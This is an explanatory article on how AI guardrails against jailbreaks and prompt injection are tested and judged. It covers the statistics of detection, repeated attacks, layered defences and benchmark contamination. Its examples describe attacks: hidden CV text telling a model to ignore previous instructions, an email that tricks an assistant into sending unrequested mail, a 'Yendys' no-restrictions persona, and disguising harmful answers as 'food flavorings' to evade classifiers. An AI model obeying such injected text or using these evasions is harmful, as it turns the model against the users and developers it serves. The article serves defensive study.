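# From prototype guardrail to production defence: how AI security tools are hardened against attackers and judged adequate

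## What a guardrail is and what changes when attackers face it

A guardrail is a component that inspects what goes into or comes out of an AI system and can block, flag or reroute it. The system is usually built on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Companies increasingly connect these models to mailboxes, files and other software. Developers train the models to refuse harmful requests, and a guardrail adds a separate layer of protection. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes guardrails as mechanisms that monitor and control a model without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. Under its formal definition, an attack succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model produces the harmful result, so either layer can stop an attack.

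### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the model's own user writes a prompt that gets past its safeguards. Microsoft's documentation for a content filter gives a harmless example in which the user says that an update is installing and that the chatbot must from now on be "Yendys", a chatbot without restrictions.

In a prompt injection, a third party tries to redirect a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements. Without accessing the recruiter's system or relying on a mistake by the recruiter, one candidate adds hidden text to the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

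*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack against the developer's intent and a prompt injection as an attack against the user's. Jailbreaks usually aim to produce content that is dangerous to the public, while injections usually target a particular person's data, files or accounts. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, defines prompt injection more broadly, to include a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. In August 2026, OWASP again ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks (*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Infosecurity Magazine), although recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten.

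Prompt injection is hard to prevent because an LLM receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. Programmers can send a database its commands and data separately, so that it never runs data as a command. David C argues that, because LLMs lack this separation, it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

### The email assistant

Suppose a small software team runs an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it and can send messages. Anyone can email the user, so anyone can put text in front of the model. The team trains a classifier to spot injected instructions in incoming mail, writes a set of attacks to test it, and finds that the classifier catches 97% of them. This classifier is a prototype, meaning a guardrail that works on its authors' own tests but that nobody has yet tested and reviewed against attackers who know it is there.

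Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest, *LLMail-Inject*, that closely resembles the team's situation. They built a simulated email assistant, put several guardrails around it and invited people to attack it by email. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. A submission succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the guardrail did not detect it, and the model then sent a message that the user had never asked for, with the required recipient and content. One successful email reads like a note from a stressed colleague rather than a hacker's command. The sender, Nate, says the boss is yelling, asks for a confirmation to be sent to a certain address and offers pizza and beer as thanks.

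### Where a guardrail can sit

The team's classifier sits before the model, so the model doesn't have to run on anything the classifier blocks. But the text that reaches an assistant comes partly from the user and partly from the tools it calls, and Microsoft lists user input and tool responses as separate points at which a guardrail can act. A guardrail on the chat box alone would never inspect Nate's email, which arrives through the mailbox tool.

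A guardrail placed after the model inspects the answer, either once it is finished or while the model is still writing it. It can block an answer that looks harmful without recognising the attacker's trick, so attackers disguise the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that read only the answer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, responded with a guardrail that reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. In red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system to find its weaknesses), people found serious vulnerabilities at less than half the previous rate per query, though that comparison rests on 2 vulnerabilities against 13. The new guardrail used about 50% more computation.

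Guardrails can also monitor a model's internal computations. As an LLM processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A small classifier called a probe can learn which activation patterns accompany harmful content. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces the activations. TaskTracker, one of the guardrails in the email contest, compares the activations before and after the model reads outside material and flags drift away from the user's task. Teams that rent a model through an online interface normally cannot use these guardrails because they cannot read the activations.

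The remaining place for a guardrail is in front of the tools. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a guard that intercepts an agent's tool calls, file operations and shell commands before they reach the computer. Text filters do not directly control this step. In the email assistant, such a guard would hold each outgoing message and compare it with what the user asked for. This is also the natural place for a hard limit, a restriction that ordinary code or permissions enforce whatever the model outputs. For example, the team could let the assistant draft messages but deny it permission to send them. David C puts more weight on such limits than on detection, and passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

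### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest guardrails are rule-based and block text that matches a fixed pattern, such as a list of phrases. They are fast and easy to understand, but they work poorly against prompt injection because an attacker can rephrase "ignore previous instructions" in many ways. Nate's email contains nothing close to that phrase.

A small classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is typical. Its two versions have 22 million and 86 million parameters, which is tiny by LLM standards. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer texts. In Meta's demonstration, it gives "Hello, world!" a score of 0.001 and a blatant attack a score of 1.000.

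An LLM judge is a full-sized model prompted to decide whether a text contains an attack. It can consider context, such as whether an instruction addresses the human reader or the assistant, but every check requires another run of a large model. Many products combine methods. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that Meta uses in production. It combines a small classifier, a model that audits an agent's reasoning, an analyser for insecure code, and scanners that developers can write as simple text patterns.

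To turn a score into a decision, the developer has to choose a threshold, the score above which the guardrail acts. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.90 stops an email that scores 0.93, while one with a threshold of 0.95 delivers it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail blocks or flags. In practice, developers often decide what false positive rate they can tolerate and set the threshold to meet it. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the thresholds of their classifiers to keep false positives below 5% on test emails, and Cunningham and colleagues set theirs for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The team's 97% means little without a false positive rate, because a classifier that flags every email catches 100% of attacks.

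A system can also act on a score without refusing the request. In a later design by Cunningham and colleagues, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one, which made the decision. A false alarm at the first stage therefore led to some extra computation rather than a refusal.

The email contest allows a rare comparison of the methods on the same attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the Phase 1 submissions that had triggered the email tool, and separately ran the guardrails on 1,000 real business emails from Enron's archive.

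| Guardrail | Attacks caught | Harmless Enron emails flagged | Average submissions before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68%, depending on version | 0.0% | 89 |
| Activation probe (TaskTracker on the Phi-3 model) | 76.1% | 4.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 5.0% | 506 |
| All together, if any one flags | 99.8% | 10.0% | – |

The catch rates and the false alarms come from separate runs, so the thresholds may not match exactly. Still, the text classifier had the lowest catch rate and was the only detector that raised no false alarms on the Enron mail. It is a commercial Microsoft product and the detector most similar to what the team has built. A lower threshold might have caught more attacks but raised some false alarms.

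### What an attacker knows and learns

Whether these figures would hold up depends on the attacker, so a security test begins with a threat model, which defines who the attacker is, what they know and can do, and what must be protected. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access.

An attacker with full knowledge has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states. The attacker can then calculate how small changes to the text would move the score, and make the ones that lower it. An attacker with access only to scores submits texts and sees the score for each. If a rewording lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.88, the attacker learns that it helped, even though the guardrail blocked both versions. An attacker with the least access sees only the final output, which for a guardrail may be only whether it blocked the text.

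Even limited feedback helps an attacker. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, or *SoK* (2026) for short, assumes that an attacker without inside access still observes refusals, adapts the prompt and may practise on a substitute model. If the team has built its classifier on a publicly downloadable model, an attacker can practise on a very similar one. Participants in the email contest could not read the assistant's answers, but they knew which guardrail they faced, and after each submission they learned whether the email had escaped detection and whether it had triggered the tool.

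Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they think a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's resources. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on ordinary hardware was never secure in the sense cryptographers use. Whether a guardrail is good enough for a particular use is a separate question, and there the cost of an attack does matter, since few strangers may be willing to rent a cluster of graphics processors to fool one email assistant.

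### Why an attack is different from an error

A spell-checker that misses 3% of misspellings in testing will miss roughly 3% of its users' misspellings, because nobody chooses their typos to defeat it. The team's classifier also missed 3% of its test attacks, but attackers choose their inputs. Once an attacker finds one email that gets through, they can send it, or variations on it, every time, so the share of test attacks that the classifier missed no longer predicts the share of real attacks it will miss.

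The attacker also learns from refusals and needs only one route, and repeated tries add up. In Phase 1 of the contest, some 3,000 of about 371,000 submissions succeeded from end to end, or less than 1%. The success rate on the fourth level, where the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another email, was much higher when counted by team. Of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 60% eventually did so. With all the guardrails in place, the figure was about 17%. "Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts or the share of attack goals that succeed, so a reported rate can mislead badly if it is unclear which was counted.

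Guardrails are still useful despite these weaknesses. About 19% of the submissions that the guardrails detected had triggered the email tool, compared with only 4% of those they missed. Toning an email down to avoid detection seems to make the attack less effective, although part of the gap is probably because participants also sent emails that were not attacks to see how the guardrails reacted. Failed attempts also leave traces. David C advises developers to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works.

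### What the team does not yet know

A guardrail is production-grade if its developers have tested it against a stated attacker, its cost and false-alarm rate are acceptable on real traffic, and somebody maintains it after release. Cunningham and colleagues report in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version of the company's classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. They say these drawbacks limited how widely Anthropic could deploy it.

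By that definition, the team still has much to learn, starting with how the classifier performs on attacks that the team did not write. The contest's text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of the Phase 1 attacks but fewer than half of those from Phase 2, which participants had written against improved defences. The model card for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the predecessor of Llama Prompt Guard 2, warns that the classifier is "not immune to adaptive attacks", meaning attacks designed against that particular defence.

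The team also does not know the false positive rate on its users' real mail. Work email is full of instructions ("please send the report"), and a set of synthetic test messages may contain too few of them. In the Enron test, each guardrail's false positive rate stayed close to the 5% target, but together the guardrails flagged one harmless email in ten. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider that too many for a deployed system without further calibration.

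If the classifier crashes or times out, the surrounding code either delivers the email unchecked, which gives attackers a reason to cause crashes, or holds it, which turns every fault into an outage. This choice has to be deliberate, and the application has to detect the fault before it can act on it. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check that the filter's result contains no error.

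Some input may reach the model without passing through the classifier. The content filter Microsoft documents does not cover audio models such as Whisper, and it can detect injections in documents only if the developer marks where each document begins and ends. The team should check whether its own classifier covers attachments, calendar invitations and anything past the 512th token of a long email. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, chief executive of the security company Mindgard, explains that a guardrail and the model behind it can also process the same characters differently, so that text hidden in emoji is lost before the guardrail classifies it but reaches the model intact. He therefore recommends testing a guardrail inside the real application, since testing the classifier alone would not reveal the mismatch.

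Finally, the team has not decided who will repair the classifier once someone breaks it. Between the two phases of the contest, the organisers updated the text classifier and the probes, rewrote the judge's prompt and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. In Phase 2, no submission got past the full set of guardrails in front of GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers made all the changes at once, nobody can tell which ones stopped the attacks, but every change required people with time and records of earlier attacks.

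## What arithmetic says about a guard that is sometimes wrong

The email team's classifier caught 97% of the attacks in its own test. Even if it did as well on real mail, the team would not know how many of the classifier's alarms would be real, how likely a persistent attacker would be to get through, how much a test with no errors proves, or what a second guardrail would add. A short calculation can address each question, but these calculations suit random errors better than deliberate attacks, so it matters where their assumptions fail.

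### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a guardrail screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that it detects 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 99 attacks but also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

In general, let b be the share of requests that are malicious (the base rate), d the share of malicious requests that the guardrail flags, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alarms that are real:

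b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on how the false positive rate, f, compares with the share of requests that are malicious, b. Perfect detection would catch one more attack, and still only 2% of alarms would be real. Cutting false positives tenfold, to 0.05%, would leave about 500 false alarms, and 17% of alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.01%, the same as b.

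The argument predates LLMs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a program detected every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected that the security officer would learn to ignore alarms that were so often false. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

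Modern injection detectors face the same problem. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector with an F1 score above 0.98, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. They calculated that 89% of its alarms would be real if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were. A test set that is half attacks, or even a tenth, therefore makes a detector look far more precise than it will be on ordinary mail.

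How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. If the guardrail in the first example refuses every request it flags, one harmless request in 200 fails, which could be acceptable in some products. If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the same 5,000 false alarms take about 167 hours. If the alarm only sends the request to a stronger classifier, as in the two-stage design by Cunningham and colleagues, the false alarms mainly take up computing time.

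Unflagged requests are much less likely to be attacks than flagged ones, with only one attack among about 995,000. But a guardrail that never flagged anything would still classify 99.99% of all requests correctly, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether a guardrail works.

### What moving the threshold does

Engineers plot the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as a curve, with the false positive rate on one axis and the share of attacks caught on the other. The guardrail flags nothing at one end of the curve and everything at the other. Changing the threshold only moves the guardrail along this curve, so a developer who wants to catch more attacks at the same false positive rate needs a better classifier.

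Reducing false alarms can also sharply reduce the number of attacks caught. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, an early injection detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold while flagging about 3% of harmless inputs. At a threshold strict enough to limit false positives to 1%, it caught 12.8%. On the million requests above, the stricter setting would cut false alarms from about 30,000 to 10,000 and catch 13 of the 100 attacks instead of 23. Fewer than one alarm in 700 would be a real attack at either setting.

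Detectors are therefore best compared at a low, fixed false positive rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses 1%, because an assistant processes far more harmless tool outputs than injected ones. The paper sets each threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for scoring, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. A team deploying a detector has to choose the threshold beforehand.

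Sometimes no threshold is good enough. Shire and Kim tried every setting from 0 to 1 on three detectors they had trained, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of a set of harmless prompts. The prompts came from public collections and touched on security, so they were harder than ordinary traffic. No setting qualified, and the best detector still flagged 23% of the prompts on average. On the full set of difficult harmless prompts, that detector gave 32% a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1. Few scores fell in between, so moving the threshold could prevent hardly any of the false alarms.

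After Shire and Kim retrained the detector with 419 difficult harmless examples added to its training data, its false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar, purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the prompts from public collections.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt has a chance p of getting past the guardrail and that attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of success within 10 attempts, 50% within 69 and 63% within 100. To hold the attacker to a 1% chance over 100 attempts, the guardrail could let through only about one attempt in 10,000.

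False alarms multiply in the same way when a guardrail checks a long document piece by piece and flags the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that reads a 2,000-word document in 402 windows. With a 1% false positive rate per window, the formula implies that it would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length. The true figure would be lower if neighbouring windows share much of their text, as they probably do. Even so, a threshold that suits short emails can be useless for long ones.

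The retry formula applies to one request with a fixed chance of success, and it can give wrong results when used with an average over many requests. Suppose that half of a set of forbidden requests get through 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. The average is about 5%, so the formula would predict that 99% of the requests succeed within 100 attempts. The actual figure is about 55%, because nearly all of the easy half succeed but only about 10% of the hard half do.

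Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from best-of-N, a jailbreak method that retries a prompt with small random changes until one version works. The data covered 159 harmful prompts and several leading models of the time. For each prompt, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all prompts rose much more slowly and roughly followed a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks in proportion to the number of attempts raised to a fixed negative power. A small group of very resistant prompts caused the difference. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law because every prompt eventually worked on it, leaving no resistant group.

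A small test can predict the result of a large attack if the chance of success varies between requests in a regular way. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have still not succeeded after N attempts then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is estimated from the test data. For example, if 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16%, will not have succeeded after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

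They also found that the attack that works best on the first attempt may not work best over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a specialised attack called ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A team that tests each attack only once could therefore misjudge which is more dangerous.

Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that it follows no fixed power law because the exponent keeps changing as attempts increase. He fitted his model to 100 altered versions of each prompt and predicted the results for 10,000. On two small open models, his estimate of the share of prompts for which every attempt had failed was off by a factor of about 1.2, while the method of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. Both methods cover only random variation,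 and Biroli says that his does not describe attacks that improve a prompt step by step.

The height of these curves is less certain than their shape, because another AI model usually decides which answers count as harmful. On the same answers, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% and the other 0.3%. In a blind check, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged harmful requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. This gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 50% using an LLM judge and 42% in an informal reading by people. Even at 42%, one refusal is poor evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time.

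### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose the team runs n independent trials and nothing gets through. If the true bypass rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. This is called a 95% upper bound. After 300 clean trials it is about 1%, and by the retry formula, an attacker who can try many times could still have a large chance of getting through at that rate.

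| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the bypass rate | Chance of a bypass within 100 attempts at that rate | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

So even after 300 clean trials, an attacker with 100 attempts could still be more likely than not to defeat the guardrail. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 300 clean trials for each attempt the attacker gets to show that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 1%.

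The trials also have to be independent. If the team's 300 attacks are 30 ideas, each paraphrased ten ways, and the classifier treats paraphrases alike, the first row of the table is closer to the truth than the second. More trials help, but a team can run only so many. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any maximum number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which observing zero harms cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

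Counting successes and failures also discards information. A jailbreak with one chance in 100 of working and one with one chance in a billion look the same if each was tried once and failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, even if it did not do so in the test. They plot the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme values should lie close to a straight line, then extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

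A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test of 900 queries with no failures would have given the team only an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate, not a forecast. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. Their method also concerns a model whose answers vary between runs. A text classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so a team would have to change the method before applying it to one.

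Finding rare failures directly also remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a model's rare unwanted behaviours. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until the behaviour appears, then training a copy of the model on those examples.

### Two guardrails that miss the same attacks

How much a second guardrail helps depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. If two guardrails each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, both miss the same attack only 0.25% of the time, or one time in 400. That is a twentyfold reduction in successful attacks compared with one guardrail. But if the second misses half of what the first misses, the joint rate is 2.5%, or one in 40, so adding it only halves the number of successful attacks.

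Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If the guardrails miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two guards each miss 5% of attacks, a correlation of 0.47 between their misses produces the 2.5% figure. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the rate at which both miss, from 0.25% when their misses are independent to about 0.7%.

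Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks both missed the same action, using 560 agent actions that a guardrail should have blocked, such as harmful commands. Two LLM judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Using judges from different vendors did not clearly help. Pairing a judge with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

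One likely reason is that some harmful actions are hard for any LLM to recognise, while a pattern-matcher fails on different ones. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to this shared difficulty, depending on how one measures it. The result for the rules is encouraging but rests on seven joint misses, too few to establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in an unfamiliar collection about cloud services and similar systems. With that miss rate, they would catch only about half of the harmful actions the judge misses, even if their errors were fully independent of the judge's.

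A guardrail's own score was also a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed. The judges had already caught nearly all of the same cases. For the email team, a second classifier trained on similar data could therefore score well alone and still add very little.

Yang's actions were a fixed set that nobody adapted to the guardrails. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an older open model behind seven safeguards, using an attacker who knew which defence was in place. Wherever they had enough data to compare, more attacks got through the full stack than they had predicted from measuring the layers separately. False refusals on their test prompts were also higher than predicted, at 83% instead of 60%. The team therefore has to measure the whole stack, because multiplying the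 scores of its parts can mislead in both directions.

### An attacker who searches

The retry formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. An attacker who resends a blocked email unchanged to a text classifier gains nothing, because the score will be the same. But an attacker who rewords the email learns from each refusal, so the chance of success can rise. Suppose it starts at 1% and is multiplied by 1.05 after each attempt. After 50 attempts, the attacker has an 88% chance of having succeeded at least once, compared with 39% if the chance had stayed at 1%.

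Reuse matters even more. At a 1% bypass rate, the first success takes 100 attempts on average. If that email then works reliably and the attacker shares it with 1,000 people who each use it once, the total is 1,001 successes in 1,100 attempts. The success rate per attempt has risen from 1% to 91%, though the guardrail hasn't changed. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, is more valuable still because its finder can reuse it for other requests.

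Random testing is a poor way to find such inputs. If one in a million possible emails always gets through, 300 random trials have a 0.03% chance of including one. An attacker who gets feedback may find one by building on attempts that partly succeed.

A bypass rate also applies only to the kind of attack used to measure it. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one search method got 3% of harmful requests past a guard classifier. Another method, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got 19% past the same classifier with a thirtieth of the search effort. A bound calculated from the first method would have been badly wrong for the second.

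The team should therefore not treat the upper bound from a clean test as a limit on what an attacker can do. A capable attacker can always fall back on random attempts like the team's, so the true bypass rate in random testing is closer to the minimum such an attacker can achieve. The calculation is most useful for rejecting a guardrail. If random attempts already get through too often, the team doesn't need to hire an expert to find out whether the guardrail will hold.

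### What theory has proved about filters

Better training might reduce all these error rates, but a perfect filter may not be possible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient prompt filter can exist. The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation.

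A harmless prompt can be worded in many ways, and the choice of wording can carry hidden data. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle, then encode the puzzle in the wording of a prompt that looks innocent. The model extracts the puzzle, takes the time to solve it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

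The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and lacks full access to the model's internals while in use. It therefore applies to a small text classifier in front of a large model, but not to an LLM judge of the model's own size or a probe that reads the model's activations. Most importantly, the proof constructs a special model that solves the puzzles. Ball and colleagues concede that this model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that flaws that once looked equally artificial have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

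They also prove versions that hold against much more powerful prompt filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. They show that for any model, one can construct a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient output filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

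Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) popularised the result by saying that such systems "can never be completely safe". That is broader than the theorem, which shows only that some models defeat every fast filter. The theorem also doesn't quantify how often a filter will fail or how much effort an attacker will need. It does rule out a general method for building a fast external filter that is guaranteed to work on any model, so a vendor who promises one is overpromising.

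A separate argument comes from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. *LLM Censorship* (2023) applies this to models that write code. No algorithm could filter their output so as to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The paper adds that the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers.

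*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) makes the more general point that no guardrail can enforce an undecidable policy exactly, so anyone who writes such a policy should expect enforcement errors. These errors can all be false alarms rather than bypasses. A guardrail that blocked every program except those on a short list of known harmless ones would miss nothing, but it would refuse a lot of useful code. Hard limits avoid this problem because ordinary code can check them exactly, for example by confirming that the user has approved a message before the assistant sends it.

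## Fixed test sets and benchmark scores

The email team's 97% came from a fixed test set, a list of attacks that a tester writes before the evaluation and does not change in response to the defence. A full test also includes harmless prompts. The tester labels each item, runs the guardrail on it and compares the verdict with the label. The tester can then report a detection rate for the attacks and a false positive rate for the harmless prompts, or a single accuracy figure, which is the share of verdicts that match the labels.

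Fixed tests are the usual evidence for a prototype because they are easy to run. They need no skilled attackers, and anyone with the same list of prompts can repeat them or test a rival guardrail on it. Published lists, known as benchmarks, also save the work of writing prompts. But a high score on one list can be weak evidence of how a guardrail handles prompts that are not on it.

### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

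Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories. A guardrail should refuse 935 of these prompts and allow the other 510. The set combined 1,300 prompts from public collections with 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research.

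| Guardrail | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3% | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8% | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0% | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
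| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7% | 44.8% | 89.8% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5% | 49.9% | 65.7% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 38.0% | 4.5% | 99.4% | – | – |

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, lost 57.2 points between the public prompts and the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5, although it was far less accurate to begin with. Young concludes that buyers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

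The accuracy figures depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A guardrail that refused everything would score 65% overall, higher than seven of the ten models. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are, so a permissive guardrail would be less accurate on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both.

LlamaGuard-3-8B seems to be such a case. Its accuracy halved, but the totals imply that it refused a similar share of the public attacks (21–22%) and the new ones (19–27%). The ranges allow for any result on the ten new harmless prompts. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard refused about 90% of the public attacks but only 29–36% of the new ones, so its fall in accuracy is real.

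It is also too large to be chance. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts. Granite's 6.5-point loss is within that margin, so Granite may not have got worse. Results for single categories are much weaker evidence, since several contain only ten prompts. A guardrail that catches five out of ten attacks could have a true detection rate from about 24% to 76%.

### Contamination and other explanations

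One possible cause is contamination, meaning that the guardrail's training data included test prompts or close copies of them. The guardrail may then reproduce a learned label instead of recognising an attack. Young suspects contamination but says the results cannot prove it.

Developers of other guardrails have found overlap between test sets and their own training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that, in an audit, 21.3% of the test prompts in the Aegis-2.0 benchmark overlapped with the guardrail's training data. *Baszta* (2026) presents a Polish safety classifier whose training pool accidentally included 899 of the 900 prompts in a public test set. The developers discovered this only when they checked for exact matches before reporting scores.

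A guardrail can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, which can inflate its score even when no test prompt appears in the training data. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless and every prompt in some jailbreak collection is an attack, recognising the collection is enough to get the label right. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested on it.

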